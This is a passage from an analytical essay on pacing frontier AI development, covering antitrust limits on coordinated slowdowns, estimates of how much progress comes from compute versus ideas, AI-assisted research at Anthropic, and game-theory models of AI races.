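Others think Amodei trusts companies too much. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei's first essay amounted to a plan for the industry to regulate itself on terms that suited Anthropic. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf answers that those supervisors are there only because the government requires them and can impose large fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year.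 If the evaluators earn that much, their money will come from people with a stake in the company, and if they earn a fifth of it, they will soon apply for jobs there. Amodei's second essay addresses the first complaint by calling for a law that requires the evaluators, but the gap in pay would remain.

### Why agreeing to slow down may be illegal

American antitrust law makes the second step of Amodei's plan risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and an agreement to improve their products more slowly looks a lot like one. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration*, examines this risk and the risks that companies might divide up markets or share information they should keep from each other.

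Courts treat some kinds of agreement as illegal in themselves and judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the damage to competition. An article in Lawfare proposes that federal regulators promise to judge honest safety research by the rule of reason. That would help companies share test results. A joint pause is a harder case because its purpose is to slow the product down.

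In his first essay, Amodei asked for a narrow waiver that would let companies hold certain conversations about safety. Altman had already agreed publicly that the frontier needed pacing and promised that OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators, in a reply quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). Two days after the essay, Altman added that OpenAI did not intend to wait for a waiver or legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

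On 18 September, four subscribers to AI products sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, accusing them of an illegal agreement to slow down. They want triple damages and a court order against the companies. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs built their case almost entirely from public statements, without leaked emails or secret witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance, and they cite his request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake.

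This is a problem for conditional restraint. A company that will slow down only if its rivals do has to tell them so, because they can't respond to a condition they haven't heard. The plaintiffs treat that statement as the beginning of a conspiracy. Another Lawfare article quotes a leading developer as saying it would expect to "slow down or temporarily pause" if others near the frontier verifiably did so too. A company that slows down by itself, as Sacks recommends, does not risk being accused of conspiracy.

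Lawyers disagree about how serious an obstacle antitrust law is. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks companies can already do more joint safety work than one would think from the argument about a waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the request for an exemption a "ruse". A law that limited every company's speed would largely avoid the problem, because companies would be obeying the government rather than making agreements with each other. That is a good reason to prefer the legislation in Amodei's second essay to the voluntary coordination in his first.

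The White House has not gone that far. The Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, is a set of voluntary commitments. Amodei writes that it advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. Such evaluators could one day check whether companies are keeping to a speed limit, but a voluntary accord can't force any company to accept a limit.

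### Pausing first

Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

Lifland would reverse the order and have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious. He thinks it should then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The United States should resume only if those talks fail and China's leaders seem determined to race regardless, and it should then go as slowly as it can without losing while trying to slow China down as well.

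That fallback is very close to Amodei's rule. The two disagree mainly about how long safety will take. Amodei hopes that another year or two would greatly reduce the risk. Lifland doesn't believe anyone is a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligent system. He thinks many years of slowdown are necessary, and no plausible American lead is that long. If he is right, slowing down within the lead can't solve the problem, and most of the hope lies in a treaty.

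They also differ on when to use the lead. If America is nine months ahead and pauses for three months of talks that fail, it has six months left for the fallback. Safety researchers can still use the three months of the pause, but by Amodei's reasoning those months would be more useful later, when researchers have more revealing models to study. The main reason to pause early would therefore be to make a treaty more likely, and a small increase might be enough. If a treaty would bring ten years of extra time, raising its chances by 2.5 percentage points would gain three months on average, as much as the pause uses up. This calculation treats all months as equally useful and assumes that a pause wouldn't tempt China to speed up.

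Lifland cites a draft treaty by researchers at MIRI as one of two examples of the kind he has in mind. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), they propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence. Its members would limit the scale of AI training, ban research that leads towards superintelligence, and verify compliance partly by tracking AI chips. People could keep using today's AI.

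This halt is also conditional restraint, since each country would stop because the others had. It removes the limit that Amodei's rule imposes, because nobody's lead shrinks when every country stops. But it depends heavily on verification. If every other country had stopped, a country nine months behind the leader that secretly continued at its usual speed would catch up in nine months and then pull ahead.

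## How much of frontier progress comes from compute and how much from people and ideas

The structural claim rests on the premise that compute, investment and competition determine how fast frontier AI advances. Investment and competition speed up AI mainly by increasing spending on chips and people, so one way to test the premise is to estimate how much progress comes from each. If nearly all progress came from chips, a researcher who kept a good idea quiet would slow it very little.

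The case that compute drives progress starts from *scaling laws*, which predict how much a model improves when its developer trains it with more compute. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that over a decade of evidence supports these laws. But their predictions assume that the method stays the same, and developers keep changing their methods.

### Effective compute

Researchers compare better methods with more chips by estimating how much compute the methods save. Suppose a company needs 100 units of compute to train a model to some level of ability, then finds a method that needs only 25. Each unit now does the work of four. If the company also triples its compute to 300 units, it can do what would have taken 1,200 units with the old method. That 1,200 is its *effective compute*, which is the compute it uses multiplied by the gain in efficiency.

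In this example, chips have improved threefold and the method fourfold, so effective compute has grown twelvefold. Because the two factors multiply, researchers compare them on a logarithmic scale, which attributes 44% of the growth to chips and 56% to the method. Researchers usually call the method's contribution *algorithmic progress*, although the term often covers better training data too.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used data on 231 language models to estimate how much progress came from compute and how much from better methods. They compared how well the models predicted standard collections of text, and fitted a scaling law in which model size and training data each count for slightly more every year. They used that yearly increase to measure improvements in methods. They found that the compute needed to reach a given score halved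 about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

Projected over 2014 to 2023, better methods improved models as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. The compute developers used grew about a million-fold in the same period, so it accounts for a little under two-thirds of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. A second calculation, which averages how much each factor improved the models' predictions, attributed 60–95% of the improvement to compute and 5–40% to algorithms. Besiroglu and Erdil, who co-wrote the paper, later co-wrote the Mechanize essay about inevitability. The paper's figures support their view that compute is important, but also attribute a good deal of progress to ideas.

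These numbers are less certain than they look, because developers improved their methods and bought more chips at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The paper also assumed that every developer's methods were equally good at any given moment. In a February 2026 evidence review for Epoch AI, Ho called this assumption clearly false and relayed a criticism that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Yet Ho's own best guess has risen to about tenfold a year, counting the later stages of training that the earlier paper left out. Ho gives an 80% chance that the answer lies between twofold and fiftyfold.

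Other estimates are even further apart, partly because they measure different things. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of ability falls. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* holds the data and model size fixed and estimates progress of about 1.6-fold a year. A follower can cut its costs by *distillation*, training a small model on a larger one's output, but somebody has to build the larger model first. Catch-up progress can therefore be very fast while the frontier advances much more slowly.

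### A few ideas that pay off at scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to individual inventions. They took a small modern transformer, removed its improvements one at a time, and measured how much extra compute it then needed. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the transformer design itself, they made the model only 7.9 times as efficient as an *LSTM*, the older type of network used as the baseline. (Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.) Even with published estimates added for things they hadn't tested, such as better data, the total gain was less than a factor of 100.

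They explain that some inventions help more when a developer has more compute. When they trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, the transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one. They extended these trends to the compute budgets of 2023 and calculated a total gain of 3,360-fold. Switching from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and correcting the balance between model size and training data, which developers had got wrong in 2020, contributed a further factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the total.

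Measured efficiency can keep rising even when nobody invents anything. If a company trains the same transformer design every year with more compute, its efficiency seems to grow by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM's, because the transformer's advantage widens with scale. There is no growth when the baseline is an ordinary transformer. Some of the progress that earlier studies credited to ideas may therefore have come from added compute.

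I would not lean too hard on the exact numbers.

 

The largest models in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the researchers extrapolated the trends to about 100,000 times more compute. Nobody has tuned LSTMs at that scale, so better tuning might narrow the gap. Ho finds the argument from scale fairly persuasive but thinks better data also explains a lot of the progress. AI companies spend billions of dollars on data, and models improved over the year before Ho's review without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by scale.

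Withholding an ordinary improvement delays the frontier only slightly. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, withholding a trick that saves a third of the compute causes a delay of about two months, provided nobody else finds it. In a crowded field, somebody usually will. By the same reckoning, the transformer advanced the frontier by years, so a researcher who withheld the next idea of that size could delay progress noticeably.

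The researcher may not know which kind of idea they have. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an invention that transforms large models may help small ones only a little, or even make them worse. Finding out takes a lot of compute, and by the time the researcher knows, their employer does too.

### Why better algorithms still need chips

People need chips to find better methods, so the progress that comes from better methods can't be credited to people alone. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development, and $1.8 billion on compute to run its models for users. Only around $500 million of the $5 billion paid for the final training runs of models that it released. The rest went on experiments, generating training data, unreleased models and other research. These figures come from documents for investors, which included a forecast for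 the last quarter, and Epoch AI had to guess how OpenAI had spread some of its research costs over several years.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that final runs also took a minority of research and development compute at MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that had published their accounts before listing their shares. The figure was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI.

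Models can improve while the compute used in their final training runs falls. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, according to Epoch AI, although OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and development was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Researchers need large experiments because many ideas that work in small models fail in big ones.

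Researchers at a frontier company compete with each other for chips, so if one leaves, the company will give their chips to another experiment. The company loses little if the remaining researchers have equally good ideas, but it may lose a lot if the one who left was unusually good at guessing which experiments were worth running, since a bad guess at frontier scale can waste millions of dollars.

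The same figures suggest that secrecy is more useful than it might seem. If most of the money goes on finding out what works, a company that publishes what it found saves its rivals most of the cost. Denain and Wu looked for signs that followers skip this exploration, and found some at MiniMax but not at Z.ai. A researcher who withholds results may therefore slow the followers more than the frontier.

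### Whether researchers can replace compute

How much a researcher's absence matters also depends on whether a company can make up for it with more chips. Economists describe this with the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how far a company shifts from one input to another when their relative prices change. Two inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1, meaning a company can largely replace one with the other, and complements if it is below 1. At zero, the company needs them in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers.

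Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They compared wages and compute prices with the amount of research compute per employee. The first version of their estimate was 2.58, which means researchers and compute are strong substitutes. The second was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean the two are almost perfect complements.

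The two versions give different results because they define the research input differently. In the first, the input is raw compute, which became much cheaper relative to wages. Companies responded by devoting a larger share of their spending to it, as they would if it could replace staff. In the second, the input is experiments near the size of the largest current models. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though compute got cheaper. Companies still devoted a larger share of their spending to these experiments, which suggests that they needed them.

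Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two estimates. The second seems closer to how frontier research works, since researchers learn little about today's models from testing one the size of GPT-2, but its data are worse. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company for one year. Whitfill and Wu also assumed, for lack of better information, that research compute was always a third of training compute. This amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

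If compute and researchers are complements, the effect of losing a researcher depends on which input is scarce. Suppose a company has enough chips for 100 large experiments a year but only enough good researchers to design 80. Losing a researcher then means fewer experiments, and extra chips can't make up for it. If it has enough researchers to design 120, it can lose several and still run all 100. Substitutability can also weaken the effect of restraint, because a rich company could respond to a shortage of researchers by buying more chips.

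### How much more researchers speed things up

The number most relevant to restraint is the *elasticity of progress to researchers*, the percentage by which progress speeds up when the number of researchers grows by 1%. It would be about 1 if groups worked independently, each with its own chips. It should be lower in AI, because researchers share a limited supply of chips and often pursue the same ideas.

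In an online discussion soon after the release of ChatGPT, one safety researcher guessed that 10% more people doing capability work would speed up progress by about 3%, an elasticity of 0.3. The researcher allowed for crowding and the importance of compute, but called the argument rough and didn't derive the estimate from data.

Taken at face value, it means that if a tenth of capability researchers stopped, an advance that would have taken five years would take about two months longer. If half of them stopped, progress would be about 19% slower, and the same advance would take roughly 14 months longer. Those delays are useful, but they require a lot of researchers to stop.

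Dividing these delays by the number of researchers would not show what one person's refusal achieves, because the guess is about adding or removing typical researchers, and researchers' contributions are very uneven. The elasticity would also fall if chips became scarcer, and rise if a company had more chips than its staff knew how to use.

The same researcher thought safety work does even less to speed up AI. If a tenth of the field worked on safety and ignored capability externalities, overall progress would be less than 1% faster. On this view, most of the acceleration that safety-minded people caused was deliberate, above all when OpenAI trained GPT-3 and showed the rest of the field that spending on scale worked better than clever ideas. If so, GPT-3 is a case of people changing how much compute the whole industry used.

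### When AI systems do much of the research

All these estimates assume that humans do the research, which is becoming less true. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that by May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since more code isn't necessarily better code. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI, and the company thinks that estimate was also somewhat too high.

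The eightfold figure is also hard to interpret because, as METR (2026) showed, it could come from a very large speedup in coding and little use for extra code, or from a smaller speedup and a lot of use for extra code. In the first case, coding would have to be at least 23 times faster, and researchers would spend most of the time they saved on other bottlenecks.

Claude is strongest when somebody else has set the goal. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. In another test, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, whereas two human researchers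 had closed 23% in about a week. But humans had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

Choosing what to work on is still mainly a human job. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which knew how each session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. When the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

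The newest evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which an outside team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, but the report kept METR's conclusions. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4.

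*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and that it tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance. If Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the company would still be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. METR thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic had attributed Mythos Preview's jump in ability to human research, though it wouldn't say what the researchers had discovered.

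One company roughly doubled its pace for reasons other than faster growth in training compute, which counts against a strict version of the structural claim. Chips still matter, however. The AI systems that now help with research run on them too, and Anthropic's spending on compute reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

### Who matters when research is automated

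Automation lets a company use chips to do research, which makes most human researchers easier to replace. If a company has 1,000 equally productive researchers and 100 of them refuse to do capability work, it loses a tenth of its research labour. If it also runs AI systems that do the work of another 9,000 researchers, it loses only a hundredth.

But this assumes that AI can do every part of the job. If it can't, the part left to people limits how much faster the whole job can go, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If AI does 80% of a project's work 50 times faster and people do the other 20% at their old speed, the project finishes 4.6 times faster, and the human part takes up 93% of the time. The few people who choose the problems and judge the results would then matter more, and so would their refusal to take part. Anthropic has already run into this limit, since its staff can't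 review code as fast as Claude writes it.

How long that lasts depends on whether AI learns to do the work that still needs people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes between better AI doing more work with the same compute and better AI taking over tasks that only people could do. Because the tasks are complements in this model, more efficient AI labour helps less and less while some of them still need people. If AI eventually takes over all of them, Anthropic expects the pace of progress to depend entirely on compute and how quickly AI finds ways to use it more efficiently. The structural claim would then be almost literally true of individual researchers.

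Even then, a shortage of chips might limit progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as far as a developer has the compute to exploit them. If *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute, capability is *T* multiplied by the smaller of *A* and *T*. With *A* and *T* both at 100, capability is 10,000. Doubling *A* alone leaves capability at 10,000, while doubling both raises it to 40,000. In such a case, a million AI researchers could greatly improve the algorithms and still have to wait for more chips before capability increased.

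A July 2026 report in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* argues that coordination could also limit progress, because even millions of virtual researchers would have to divide up their work and combine the results. METR, however, found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the findings as a sign that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away, though he calls this a naive extrapolation. In February, Ho had leaned towards the view that a shortage of compute would prevent the most extreme acceleration.

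### What survives of the structural claim

There is good evidence that compute largely determines how fast frontier AI advances. More compute probably accounts for over half of the measured progress in language models, many of the best ideas bring gains only at large scale, and researchers need expensive experiments to find new ones. A country or company with far more chips than its rivals therefore has a real advantage.

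The further claim, that a researcher who holds back changes nothing, has much weaker support. It is roughly true of someone working on ordinary improvements in a crowded field, and automation is making it more accurate. But it doesn't fit the few people who might find an advance as important as the transformer or who decide which experiments a company runs. It also fails for large groups, since even the low elasticity of 0.3 implies a delay of months if a tenth of researchers stop.

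The claim is weakest when applied to the people who control the chips. If compute sets the pace, whoever decides how much of it goes to frontier research can change the pace directly, and that decision matters more as AI does more of the research. This is a reason to prefer Lifland's cap on research compute to limits on what researchers may do.

A company that stops training could still rent its chips to rivals, though. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX already rents some of its data centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. Whether the pause slowed frontier progress would then depend on what the rivals did with the chips.

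## How rivals respond when one developer slows down

Whether a pause at one company slows frontier AI development depends on how its rivals respond. They might carry on as before, speed up because they could now take the lead, or slow down because they face less competition. The displacement claim is weakest if they slow down too.

Economists and political scientists have used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to study how rivals respond when one developer slows down. Their models show which facts the response depends on, but they can't forecast what OpenAI or Google would do.

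### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

The AI companies' position in 2026 may be closer to a game called the stag hunt than to the prisoner's dilemma Axios described. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together. Either can catch a hare alone, but a hunter who waits for the stag alone goes hungry.

Suppose two developers each choose between racing and slowing down. With made-up scores, the games differ in a single number, which is what a developer gets by racing while its rival slows:

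| This developer | Its rival | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows | Slows | 4 | 4 |
| Races | Slows | 5 | 3 |
| Slows | Races | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although they would get 4 each if both slowed down. In the stag hunt, each does best by copying the other. This gives two *equilibria*, both slowing down and both racing, in which neither developer can do better by changing only its own choice.

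A developer in a stag hunt has to judge the probability *p* that its rival will slow down. Slowing gives an average score of 4*p*, and racing gives 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so slowing is better if *p* is above two-thirds. The same calculation for the prisoner's dilemma gives a threshold of 2, which no probability can reach, so racing scores better however much the developer trusts its rival.

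The threshold in the stag hunt depends on how much a developer loses by slowing alone. If slowing alone scored 1 instead of 0, a 50% chance of the rival slowing too would be enough to justify it. A developer with a comfortable lead loses less by slowing alone than one whose rival is close behind, so it can slow on weaker evidence that the rival will do the same.

Grace's "copying game" was also a stag hunt. To tell which game AI developers are in, one would need to know what they would do if their rivals had already stopped. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he answered "I think so" (quoted in Fudenberg and Koh 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). This answer fits a stag hunt, though Hassabis gave up nothing by saying it. Amodei said he would prefer such a pause. His statement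 is less informative, because players in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer slowing together to racing together.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the contest between countries over superintelligence is a *trust dilemma* (also called a stag hunt) because racing is bad even for the winner. They expect a race to risk war, make loss of control more likely, and undermine liberal democracy. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, likewise argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. A forum post called *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* sensibly includes sliders that let readers enter their own probability of doom, since the conclusion depends heavily on it.

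*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game that researchers have used in experiments. In each round, two companies each choose between safe development, which moves them forward by 1, and unsafe development, which moves them forward by 1.5. The race lasts nine rounds on average. Unsafe development always earns more in that round, but a company that has chosen it may lose all its earnings at the end, including the prize. The chance of this rises with the number of unsafe rounds, up to a fixed maximum.

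*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a game in which each of two companies must be either always safe or always unsafe. If both are safe, each earns 59 on average. When the maximum risk is below 51.5%, the only equilibrium is for both to be unsafe, and above 92.1%, the only one is for both to be safe. In between, the game is a stag hunt, in which each company does best by matching its rival. From the same payoffs, one can calculate that at a risk of 60%, a company should be safe only if it is at least 68% confident that its rival will be. At a risk of 80%, it needs to be only 19% confident. At risks below about 13%, both companies earn more when both are unsafe than when both are safe, so there is no dilemma.

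Those risks are far higher than most AI researchers expect, but a company in this game can lose only its own earnings. As with Grace's numbers, the thresholds would be much lower if players thought a disaster was many times worse than losing the race.

### Why two patent-race models disagree

The stag hunt has only two choices, but real developers choose how much effort to put in. Their efforts are *strategic complements* if one slows when the other slows, and *strategic substitutes* if one speeds up when the other slows. The displacement claim is more plausible if they are substitutes. Efforts are complements in one classic model of a patent race and substitutes in another, because the models differ slightly in how companies pay for research.

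In the model of Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, each company pays for all its research at the start. The more it spends, the higher its chance of success in any given year, and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. Let *V* be the value of the prize, *x* the company's spending, *h* its yearly rate of success, *a* the combined rate of its rivals and *r* the interest rate. Its expected profit is

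*Vh*/(*a* + *h* + *r*) − *x*.

In the version of Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, the company pays a fixed cost *F* at the start and then *x* a year until somebody wins. Its expected profit is

(*Vh* − *x*)/(*a* + *h* + *r*) − *F*.

Suppose two companies each have a success rate of 0.25 a year, and the rival's rate doubles. The first company's chance of winning falls from a half to a third. In Loury's model, it pays the same amount for this smaller chance, so research is a worse deal. In Lee and Wilde's model, the race also gets shorter, from two years on average to 16 months, so the company's expected bill falls by a third as well. Research is as good a deal as before, and the company has more reason to hurry because any delay is more likely to lose it the prize.

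As rivals are added, each company spends less in Loury's model and more in Lee and Wilde's. By the same logic, when a competitor slows down, companies speed up in Loury's model and slow down in Lee and Wilde's. Loury's model has an exception for a company that is well ahead, which also slows down if its success rate exceeds the interest rate plus all its rivals' success rates combined.

AI development has both kinds of cost. A company that has bought chips and built a data centre can't get most of that money back if the race ends early, which resembles Loury's model. It can stop spending on salaries, electricity and rented computers, which resembles Lee and Wilde's. It is hard to predict which effect is larger.

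In each model, the invention arrives later when fewer companies compete. Even in Loury's, where efforts are substitutes, the remaining companies work harder after one leaves but replace only part of what it would have done. Each company in these models also spends more than is best for society, because part of that spending buys a chance to take the prize from a rival.

### Racing to the precipice

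*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which became a standard reference for later models of AI races, adds the possibility of disaster, which a patent race lacks. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

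A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between teams. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, while at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and that all *n* teams choose the same safety level. If one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team was going to win 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds *ε* to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so each team chooses

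*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity both make the race more dangerous. A higher *μ* makes it safer, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everybody's. In the second case, the most capable team always wins. If it leads by *Δ*, it chooses a safety level of *Δ*/*e*, which is just low enough that overtaking it isn't worth the extra risk to the second team. This is close to Amodei's idea that a leader can slow down by the length of its lead.

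Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when *μ* is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everybody knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information about where teams stand generally makes the race more dangerous, because teams that don't know their position have less reason to take risks. But public information can be safer than private information when skill matters little and enmity is low. Adding teams reduces the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

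In most versions of Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race becomes safer when a team leaves. With three teams, an enmity of 1 and no information, the chance of disaster is 33%, and it falls to zero if one team drops out. They therefore recommend encouraging teams to merge, much as OpenAI's 2018 charter promised to help a rival that was close to success. But this is only weak evidence against the displacement claim, because the teams in the model differ only in skill. None cares more about safety than the others, so a careful team can't be replaced by a reckless one.

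### Close races and frustrated laggards

In that model, the team with the highest score always wins, however narrow its advantage. Emery, Park and Trager (2022) thought this unrealistic, since luck also affects who makes a breakthrough. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, they studied two competitors and varied how *decisive* the race was, meaning how much a small advantage improves the chance of winning. They found that more decisive races were usually more dangerous.

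Learning about a rival's capability then leads competitors to compete less if they are far apart and to cut corners if they are close. The corner-cutting effect is stronger only when the race is highly decisive. In less decisive races, public information is often safer than private information, which reverses the earlier result.

Emery and colleagues also modeled races in which the loser's system could cause a disaster. The more the overall risk depended on the loser, the more dangerous the race became. Losers tend to be weak competitors who have cut corners, and each side is tempted to rely on the other's precautions. This weakens the case for a careful developer holding the lead, because winning prevents less harm if the second-place system can also cause a catastrophe.

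*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a GovAI paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), looks more closely at the competitor who is behind. In its model, two countries gain technical knowledge over time, partly by luck. In each period, a country can wait and learn more, use the most powerful version of the technology available to it, or use a weaker version that it understands better.

A country takes few risks if it is so far behind that it gives up on winning, or if it doesn't much mind losing. A bitter rival is dangerous when it is behind but still close enough to win by cutting corners. Stafford and colleagues compare such a rival to a runner who is losing and can win only by cheating. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* similarly found that players who fell behind developed less safely.

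A leader that slows down could reduce or increase the shared risk, depending on its rival. Letting a very hostile and capable rival catch up reduces the risk, because the rival no longer has to gamble. But if the rival is only moderately hostile, or too weak to win, catching up may give it a reason to act when it would otherwise have waited, which increases the risk.

Stafford and colleagues found that safety research can also increase the total risk. Making a technology somewhat safer can tempt countries into using a more powerful version that they would otherwise have avoided. Once the technology is safe enough, further improvements reduce the risk.

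### When each developer can see the other stop

Teams in the Armstrong model choose their safety level once, so none of them can respond when another slows down. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two companies that can observe each other. Each advances at a fixed speed until it stops for good. Advancing risks a disaster that would end both companies' profits, but keeping what they have already built does not.

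When the risk is low, a company continues whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, it wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. If each company can see immediately when the other stops, neither will go past the point where further progress would gain it too little to justify the extra risk, even if its rival were standing still. A company can stop at that point knowing that its rival will see it stop and have no reason to continue alone.

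This is the opposite of displacement, but it requires each company to see clearly what the other is doing and trust it to be rational. If news of a stop travels slowly, each company would rather stop second. If it travels very slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. If each company thinks its rival is likely enough to be the kind that never stops, this happens in every equilibrium. When trust is moderate, faster news can do harm, because each company loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first.

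Fudenberg and Koh also assumed that a company never gains proportionally less from its own progress when its rival is more advanced. This largely rules out a company becoming keener to advance because its rival has stopped, so their model can't test whether that would happen.

Their second paper allows companies to slow down, pause and start again. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, what counts as a safe level of capability rises steadily as safety research advances, and disaster becomes possible only when the leading company goes above it. *Pacing* here means advancing exactly as fast as the safe level. Let *g* be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the companies' top speed, *α* the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, and *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. The result depends on the danger of racing, which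 they express as a single rate of disaster:

- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- Between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, both are equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not.

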